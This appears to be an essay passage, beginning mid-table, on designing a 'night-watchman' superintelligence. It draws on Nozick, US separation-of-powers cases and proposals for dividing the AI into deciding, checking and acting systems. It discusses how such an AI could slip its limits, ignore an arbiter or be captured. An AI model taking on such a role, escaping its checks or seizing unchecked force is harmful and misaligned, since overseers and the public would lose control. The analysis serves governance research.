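| Acquiring resources | Required: sensors and police cost money | Required: auditing powerful AIs takes a lot of computing | Required: it can't defend itself without electricity | Required: inspectors and compensation cost money | Required: collecting fines costs money, though signatories could pay a fee |
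| Maintenance | Required: attackers could wait for a breakdown | Required: a breakdown would give rivals time to grow | Required: attackers exploit unrepaired faults | Required: new failures keep appearing | Required: some treaties last for centuries |
| Self-improvement | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| Succession | Unnecessary | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

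Some of these entries are debatable. I marked monitoring as merely helpful for enforcing agreements because the signatories can watch one another. Civil courts, for example, don't search for broken contracts, since someone who has lost money will usually sue.

Self-defence needs little power over other people. A machine could rely on thick walls, encryption and spare copies, and it would mainly have to monitor itself. A singleton that expected a great power to attack it would want more than that, but most of the force in these proposals serves other functions.

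In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that the powers that build the night watchman might supply its resources at first, and that it could later earn more by taking part ethically in the world economy. But its share of the world's wealth could then grow too large. If it started with 1 per cent, and its holdings grew by 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would own half of everything in just under a century without taxing or robbing anyone. A budget that states had to renew would prevent this, but states could then cut off the singleton's funding.

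No function strictly requires self-improvement, because a singleton could instead hold everyone else to a fixed level of technology. Goertzel would mostly do this with his AI Nanny, which has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. He answers the worry that it might fail to recognise a technology smarter than itself by comparing it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That answer works only while the gap stays that wide, so the Nanny has to keep everyone else well below its own level. Neyman's night watchman improves itself so that other people's AIs can improve too. Self-improvement lets a singleton restrict others less, but makes the singleton harder to keep within limits.

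The power to choose a successor is the easiest to leave out. A singleton that prevents rivals has to recognise its authorised replacement, or it might mistake it for a rival and destroy it, but someone else can choose the replacement. Goertzel's list of goals doesn't specify who would choose the Nanny's successor, but letting the Nanny choose wouldn't add to the protection it gives.

### What a shorter mandate would remove

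Threat blocking and rival prevention require the same seven powers, and the other functions require only some of those seven. So a singleton with all four candidate functions would still need all seven powers if coordination were removed from its mandate, or if rival prevention were removed but threat blocking stayed. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has only one goal, but it would still need seven of the nine powers.

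According to one reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, such an entity would have to limit access to space, so that nobody could start a self-sustaining expansion faster than everyone else. It would also have to monitor or limit the training and use of AI, hold a credible monopoly on violence, and watch people closely enough to prevent surprise attacks and attempts to overthrow it. The reader thought this was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and preferred to speed up defensive technology.

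The list is a good check on Neyman's description of the night watchman's role as "pretty limited". The same surveillance would serve both threat blocking, by watching for surprise attacks, and self-defence, by watching for attempts to overthrow the singleton. The monopoly on violence serves nearly every function. Limiting access to space mostly serves rival prevention, and sometimes coordination, so a singleton without those functions could leave access unrestricted.

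A narrow mandate most affects the need for inspection and forcible interception, which only threat blocking and rival prevention require. A singleton that only enforced agreements would need neither power unless the parties asked for it. It could compel a state to keep a promise, but it would have no reason of its own to enter a laboratory or disarm anyone who hadn't signed an agreement.

Removing a function can also shrink a power without eliminating it. Training a very powerful AI currently takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a singleton looking for rivals could concentrate on chip factories and large data centres. Looking for lone attackers with easily made weapons could mean watching everyone. If such weapons never appear, or other people can deal with them, dropping that part of threat blocking would remove the need for cameras in people's homes.

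Reducing what has to be watched can have a similar effect. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Inspectors would then check those firms instead of thousands of laboratories and garages. This wouldn't help with a weapon made from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries.

Another of Neyman's readers proposed limiting what a singleton could do with the information it collected. An investigation force would enforce a single ban, on self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses, and could search much more widely than ordinary police. It could use AI investigators, whose memories could be wiped after they reported on that subject, whereas human investigators can't forget what else they see. A second reader objected that people would have good reason to distrust the promised limits,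 and that officials would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes once they had a precedent. I think the design is still worth having, because outsiders could at least check whether the wiping worked, but it depends on nobody changing the rules later.

Two functions can be distinct even if they need the same powers, just as a town may need its water mains both to fight fires and to clean streets. The overlap matters for safety, because anyone who seized the powers for one function would also have the powers for the other.

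### How a power can create a function

An institution can also acquire a function by holding a power. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a famous argument of this kind. Some anarchists believed that even the smallest state must violate people's rights, and Nozick tried to show how a minimal state could arise without doing so.

1. Without a government, people still have rights against violence and theft, and each person may enforce their own. Many would pay a protection agency to do it for them.
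2. One agency, or a federation of agencies, comes to dominate each territory. People prefer a large agency because it can protect them against more of the people they might quarrel with.
3. A few "independents" don't join and punish wrongdoers themselves. Their ways of deciding who is guilty may be unreliable, which puts the agency's clients at risk. The agency forbids them to use those methods on its clients.
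4. Anyone may resist an unreliable trial, but only the strongest agency can do so every time. It now has a monopoly on force in practice, although it claims no special right. If it protects only the people who pay, Nozick calls it an ultraminimal state.
5. Independents can no longer threaten to punish a client who robs them. They have lost their own means of protection for the sake of the clients' safety, so the clients owe them compensation.
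6. The cheapest compensation is to protect them against those clients. An agency that does this protects practically everyone in its territory, and has become a minimal state.

Step 5 depends on what Nozick calls the principle of compensation. If people forbid you to do something that only might harm them, and the ban puts you at a disadvantage, they have to compensate you for that disadvantage. His example is stopping someone with epilepsy from driving. The others owe that person only the extra cost of taking taxis. If taxis cost $5,000 a year and running a car would have cost $3,000, they owe $2,000.

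The agency's resulting duty is to protect independents only against its own clients, because independents may still use their own methods on each other. It has to subsidise protection only for those who couldn't buy it without hardship.

Nozick also notes that the agency claims only the right to act correctly, which everybody has, but because of its monopoly it alone can act "solely by its own lights". Whoever has the most force therefore tends to get the power of interpretation. If a singleton's mandate gave that power to a court, the court's rulings would bind the singleton only as long as it chose to follow them or had been built to follow them.

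### Would a singleton owe protection to the states it disarmed?

Suppose a singleton bans war and takes away every country's weapons. A small country then can't stop its neighbour from sending people to occupy its fishing grounds. By Nozick's reasoning, those who became safer because the small country gave up its weapons owe it protection, and the singleton is the obvious body to provide it. His principle fits this case well because it covers activities that nearly everybody engages in and can't easily do without, and most countries have an army.

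A ban on building superintelligence fits less well, because Nozick requires no compensation for stopping unusually dangerous activities, such as playing Russian roulette on other people. Still, a ban that applied equally to everyone could disadvantage some countries more than others. A country with a small population, for example, might have been relying on AI to offset a neighbour's much larger army. The Gatekeeper could then owe that country protection against an ordinary invasion, even though its only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence.

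After the Second World War, the United States similarly disarmed Japan, whose 1947 constitution renounced war, and committed in a 1960 treaty to help defend it. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, so commitments of this kind don't guarantee a disarmed country's safety.

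Nozick concedes that the people who run an ultraminimal state ought to protect the independents but might choose not to, and he offers no strong incentive for them to do it. A singleton's builders could write this duty into its goals if they thought of it in advance.

Nozick's argument would be unnecessary if the singleton's goal were already to minimise violence against anyone. Nozick points out that one can care about rights without having that goal. A person might treat rights as limits on what they may do to others, so they mustn't rob anyone but needn't stop every robbery. The argument is useful for a singleton with a narrow mandate because it rests on what the singleton has done to people rather than on a general duty to help them.

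### Does a monopoly on force include a right to stop rivals?

Although Neyman's proposal takes its name from the night-watchman state, Nozick would not let a dominant agency forbid people to join a competitor, even one that might overtake it. He would let the agency stop others from using unreliable trials on its clients.

Nozick defends this with an example about nations. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is getting stronger. It could also act in self-defence if the neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of a war. But it couldn't attack a neighbour that was only building up its army, even if this made war just as likely, because the army, unlike the wheel, does harm only if somebody later decides to use it wrongly.

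Training an AI that nobody could control would be like spinning the wheel. A rival superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would be more like the army. Nozick's principle would therefore let a singleton inspect training runs and stop the unsafe ones, but require it to allow safe rivals. This is close to Neyman's option of auditing other ASIs instead of preventing them, though Neyman's audit would also check whether they intended to do anything the night watchman would want to prevent.

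Nozick himself raises the objection that by the time the rival does something wrong, it may be too strong to stop. He replies only that it is "not absurd" to hold that others must put up with being in a weaker position. That reply may be good enough for protection agencies, where a mistake could be put right later, but it is much less convincing if the rival could take over the world permanently.

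### Objections to Nozick's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a reason to doubt that there would be a monopoly. If the dominant body is a federation of agencies, its members may go on competing over prices and services, and the federation wouldn't be a state. This matters less for a singleton, which by definition has a single decision-making agency.

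A more serious problem is what Nozick has to assume about rights. A person's right to a bicycle could mean that nobody may take it without the owner's consent, or that anybody may take it if they pay for the loss. The encyclopedia article argues that Nozick's case against the anarchist needs the second, weaker rule, since the agency overrides the independents' choices and then compensates them. He relies on the stronger rule later in the book, when he argues that the state may not take people's earnings to redistribute them.

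The weaker rule would also permit much more than Nozick wants. According to the same article, a state could then tax people without their consent if the protection it gave them was worth at least as much as the tax. By the same rule, a singleton could impose any climate treaty, trade deal or border settlement that left each state no worse off. This would give it a very broad coordination function, although the argument was meant to justify a very small state.

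Varden (2009) argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that compensation can't make up for what the agency does to independents, who never agreed to its authority. It infringes their rights over how others judge and punish. States might make the same objection to a singleton. A government that had lost its army and its say over war could reasonably feel that a promise of protection didn't make up for the loss.

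These objections mostly concern whether anyone may disarm people without their consent. They do little to weaken the claim that whoever disarms people owes them protection. If the disarming was wrong, that duty is presumably at least as strong, although the victims may also be entitled to their weapons back. A singleton could avoid the duty by leaving states able to defend themselves, but it would then need enough force to keep the peace among armed states.

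## Can functions be told apart well enough to be divided among separate bodies?

Most of a singleton's functions need the same powers, so anyone who captured a single body that performed all of them would control them all. The standard remedy in constitutional design is to divide a ruler's jobs among separate bodies, which works only if people can tell which body is responsible for a particular act.

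Montesquieu gave the classic division in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). The legislative power makes general rules, the executive power carries them out, and the judicial power decides how they apply in particular cases. He thought there could be no liberty if one person or body held all three. The drafters of the United States Constitution largely agreed and gave each power to its own branch. But James Madison, a leading drafter, admitted in *Federalist* 37 (1788) that nobody had "yet been able to discriminate and define, with sufficient certainty" the three powers.

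### One act, three labels

American judges have had to distinguish between functions anyway. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stayed in the United States after his visa expired, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. A statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House of Representatives overruled this one.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the justices agreed on what the House had done but disagreed about what kind of act it was. The majority called it legislative because it changed Chadha's legal rights, so both houses had to approve it and the President had to have a chance to veto it. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was closer to a judicial act, since the House had ruled on whether particular people met a legal standard. Justice Byron White, dissenting, saw it as a limit Congress had kept on lawmaking power it had delegated to the executive.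 The legal scholar Donald Elliott later objected that the majority's answer depended on how it described Chadha's rights. If the statute gave him only a right to stay unless one house objected, the House's objection did not change his rights.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law for reducing the federal deficit. Each year the comptroller general, who audits government spending, had to estimate the deficit and list the cuts needed to reduce it to a target. The President then had to make those cuts. The majority held that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is executive work, which an official whom Congress can remove may not do. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional, but because he thought the comptroller general was making national policy, which only Congress can do, by a vote of both houses. He wrote that a governmental function, "like a chameleon,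 will often take on the aspect of the office" that performs it.

If Stevens was right, nobody can decide which body should have a job by asking what kind of job it is, because the kind of job depends partly on which body already has it.

### The Federal Trade Commission changes colour

These labels also determine whom a President can dismiss. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of them. The Supreme Court had already held that Presidents may remove executive officials at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) it ruled unanimously that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The justices reasoned that the commission had no share of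 the executive power because it filled in the details of a vague law, reported to Congress and advised courts.

President Trump dismissed another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025, again without citing a reason the law allowed. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who can't answer for officials he can't remove. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and Roberts counted all of this as executing the law. He put the commission "well within the heartland" of executive power, so he saw no need to say where that power ends.

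Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but he described the FTC's rule-making and in-house judging as legislative and judicial. He suggested that Congress might never have given such powers to independent commissions if it had known that Presidents would come to control them. Congress granted the powers by simple majorities, but taking them back would probably require two thirds of both houses to override a President's veto.

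The ruling left the status of several officials in doubt, including judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and lower-ranking officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices left Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in her post. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", while Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) emphasises that the administration hadn't let Cook argue her case. An exception based on history may be sensible, but it doesn't help classify a new kind of task.

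An unresolved dispute over the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, shows how awkward offices with mixed functions are to classify. Her office is part of the Library of Congress and advises Congress, but it also registers works and makes rules. Trump dismissed her in May 2025, and that September an appeals court let her return while she challenged the dismissal. According to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025), two of the three judges held that she works for Congress. The third called copyright regulation "squarely a component of the executive branch", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*.

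The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in office for now. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) quotes the justices as saying this was not a ruling on the merits. The appeal was still open in September 2026, when the Constitutional Accountability Center filed a brief on behalf of two members of Congress.

Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, discusses a choice that Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised during the *Slaughter* hearing about an office that does both executive and other work. Judges could strip the office of its executive tasks, which Reid thinks might wreck the copyright registration system, or they could leave the tasks in place and limit the President's power of removal. The choice is hard because separating the two kinds of work could damage both.

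### Is there a test?

The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill argues in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* that there is no principled way to tell the three powers apart in disputed cases. She finds a problem with each of the obvious tests.

Defining lawmaking as whatever settles the rights and duties of people outside government would not clearly separate it from carrying out the law. For example, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission grants a licence for a dam, it settles an outsider's rights while carrying out a statute.

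Lawmaking and execution can't always be told apart by whether they apply generally or to individuals. If the commission requires every applicant to report how its dam would affect fish, that rule is general, but it fills in the details of the statute just as a decision on a single licence does.

Important policy choices do not distinguish lawmaking from executing the law either. Prosecutors who decide to ignore misleading advertisements for time-shares are making policy, but most people would still say that they are executing the law.

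Some scholars classify acts by procedure instead. On their view, an act is legislative if it has to pass both houses and go to the President. Magill replies that this can't be the whole test, because Congress could then decide an individual's court case as long as it followed those steps.

Tradition supports different answers depending on the period, especially before and after the New Deal. Assigning each task to the most competent institution doesn't settle the question either, because people who disagree about who should have a power will usually disagree about who is competent to use it.

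Magill accepts that some cases are clear. Congress is legislating when it authorises a road, and an official who issues the cheque for it is executing the law. These cases don't help a judge decide whether Congress may tell the executive to design a whole national network of roads, railways and air routes.

She isn't alarmed by this, because American power is already scattered among many officials with different constituencies and incentives, who are unlikely to conspire. A singleton might lack this protection, because its parts could be copies of one machine, with no constituencies.

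### Three replies

Waldron's *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013) defends the division as a sequence of stages. Before a government uses force against someone, it should make a general rule, publicly and in advance, and then apply it to that person's case through a fair process. Each stage has its own discipline, and a government that goes straight to force skips something valuable even if it picks the right target. On this account, whether the fish rule is really legislative matters less than whether the commission announced it before judging anyone by it, which people can usually determine.

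The legal scholar Christoph Möllers, in *The Three Branches* (2013), distinguishes the powers by scope and timing. Legislation is general and looks to the future, while courts decide individual cases about the past. The executive falls between the two and connects them. On this view the powers are positions on a scale, so Magill's examples are much weaker objections to the distinction. The fish rule is nearer the legislative end than a single licence is. But the scale doesn't show where one body's authority should end and another's should begin.

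A simpler reply is that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is certainly not one. The FTC's history is a problem for this reply. Roberts said that Slaughter's "is not a close case", but in 1935 all nine justices had reached the opposite conclusion about the same commission. The FTC has gained powers since then, but Roberts thought the 1935 description of it was "almost fictional" even at the time.

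People mature gradually, but legislators set a fixed age of adulthood. The drafters of a singleton's mandate could similarly assign every AI training run above a stated amount of computing to one body. This threshold would prevent many disputes, but states could keep their training runs just below it, and somebody would have to update it over time.

The constitutional theorist Aileen Kavanagh points out that people also disagree about what the separation of powers is for. Some want it to curb abuse, while others want each task to go to the body best suited to it. Neyman's two ways of dividing the night watchman roughly correspond to these aims.

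### Dividing the night watchman by subject

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that one system could protect people from biological threats, another could prevent the deployment of unsafe AI, and a third could negotiate between countries to prevent war. These are separate functions, since any of them could fail while the others succeeded.

Suppose a state is secretly training a powerful AI in a data centre under an army base. It has trained the AI on pathogen data and says the purpose is to design vaccines. The base has air defences that would fire on intruders.

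The AI-safety system would claim the case, but the state could reply that it hasn't deployed anything. The biological system would also claim it, because an AI that can design vaccines might be able to design germs. The peace system would object to any raid, because a raid could start a war. If the AI turned out to be safe but as powerful as the watchman, the case might belong to none of them, since none has the job of preventing rivals.

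The functions are distinct, but one event can affect all of them. Comparing success conditions shows whether two functions differ, but not who should respond when an event affects both.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and that a raid would cut this to 1 per cent. If the raid has a 5 per cent chance of starting an equally catastrophic war, it lowers the total risk to about 6 per cent and is worthwhile. If the chance of war is 15 per cent, the raid raises the total risk to about 16 per cent, and it would be better to wait.

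The AI-safety system would favour the raid in both situations because it considers only AI, and the peace system would oppose it in both because it considers only war. Giving each system a veto would prevent the raid even when it would help, while letting each act alone would lead to the raid even when it does more harm than good. Somebody has to compare the two risks to decide correctly.

The drafters could put the AI-safety system in charge of all training runs and require it to consider the risk of war. But it would then also be doing the peace system's job, probably with less skill.

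### Dividing it by stage

Neyman's other design resembles the branches of a government. One system decides what to do to keep the peace, another checks that the proposed action is within the night watchman's limits, and a third takes the action. Every case goes through the same stages, so disputes are about where one stage ends and the next begins, rather than whether the secret data centre is a matter of AI, germs or war.

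Suppose someone notices the base using an unusual amount of electricity. Confirming the suspicion means searching the base. The search might count as an action, which needs approval, or as gathering facts for a decision. Neyman doesn't assign the job of watching to any of the three systems.

The deciding system then proposes to cut off the power and seize the chips. The checking system must determine whether the mandate allows this. If the mandate covers only AIs that could rival the night watchman, the answer depends on a forecast of what this AI will become, which the deciding system has already made. If the checking system makes its own forecast, it is deciding the case a second time, but if it accepts the existing one, the deciding system controls its own limits. American courts have changed their approach to a similar question. From 1984 they usually had to accept an agency's reasonable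 reading of an unclear law, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to use their own judgment.

The acting system reaches the base and finds that its power line also supplies a hospital. Meanwhile, the engineers are copying the AI to another site. The system can ask for a new decision and risk letting the copy get away, or it can choose for itself. Orders loose enough to let it adapt would also let it make policy.

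The deciding system could also choose to do nothing because it favours the state concerned. The checker reviews only proposed actions, so it would have nothing to review, just as most decisions not to prosecute go unreviewed. Other countries could have a right to complain to the checker, but if the checker could order the other bodies to act, it would again be a second decider.

Waldron's and Möllers's accounts suggest that Neyman's list leaves out the stage of making rules. The founding treaty could require every state to register large data centres and open them to inspectors. The secret site would then break a public rule by being secret, and nobody would need to forecast what the AI might become before ordering an inspection. The functions would also be easier to tell apart, because the registration rule would apply to every state in future, the inspection order to one state now, and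 a later ruling on compensation to one past event. The forecast would still matter for anything more drastic than an inspection, such as destroying the site, which a court couldn't undo.

The two designs also fail differently. Suppose each of the three systems has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. In the design by subject, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt, and it could do great damage alone because each system needs its own monitoring and interception powers. In the design by stage, suppose no weapon works without codes from all three systems, much as launching an American land-based nuclear missile takes more than one officer. The night watchman could then attack someone wrongly only if all three were corrupt, which has a one in a million chance of happening. But there would still be about a 3 per cent chance that a single corrupt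 system could block every action, including one to stop a plague.

The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the systems being independent. If one laboratory made all three from the same underlying model, a flaw in one would probably be in the others too, and the chance of all three being corrupt could be close to 1 per cent. Rival powers could each build one, which would reduce this risk but make deadlock more likely.

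### Who gets the last word?

Neyman compares disputes over the night watchman's role to disputes over the meaning of statutes, which American courts settle. A group of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans could decide them, though Neyman leaves open who would appoint the group. Neyman's variant with an American and a Chinese night watchman has the same gap. If the American one wanted to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one wanted to stop the American one from intervening, the proposal would provide no way to settle the dispute.

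There is an old argument that whoever settles such disputes is the real ruler. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly told King George I in a 1717 sermon that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. The argument fits the design by subject quite well. Since the AI-safety system always favours the raid and the peace system always opposes it, an arbiter that only decided whose case it was would be deciding whether to raid the base.

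American experience suggests that having the final say isn't enough to make someone a ruler. In *Slaughter*, six justices probably brought dozens of agencies under the President's control, but they couldn't run any of those agencies themselves. They also can't start a case, command troops or raise a tax.

A government can also function for a long time without settling who has the final say. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a ruling by the European Union's highest court about the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. Neither court gave up its claim to the final say, and the bank went on buying bonds. They could leave the question open because neither could send an army against the other. The night watchman might have only hours to settle such a question before the engineers copied the AI.

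Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for separate bodies, since a democratic world republic would qualify. A divided night watchman would be one singleton if its parts, including the arbiter, reliably reached a single decision. If they could deadlock or fight each other, there would be no singleton, however well each part did its own job.

The arbiter would become the real singleton if it could take up cases uninvited, impose its own plans, decide how far its authority extended, and command the acting system. The founders could deny it all of these powers and let it only choose, by a deadline, between proposals that the other systems brought to it. If it missed the deadline, a default would apply, such as a 30-day halt to the training run. A halt is easier to reverse than destroying the base, although enforcing one might still mean a confrontation with the army.

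The acting system is probably the greater danger, because it would hold the weapons and could ignore the arbiter unless its builders had made it obedient or it needed the other systems' codes.

Dividing the jobs would also do little good if a later ruling could reunite them. When the Supreme Court removed the FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal, it left the commission's powers in place, so the President gained control of powers that Congress may have granted only because he couldn't control them. The night watchman's founders could instead make a system's powers lapse if it loses its independence, which would remove most of the reward for capturing it. But an attacker could then switch off the protection against plagues just by compromising the system responsible for it, so the founders would need a replacement ready.
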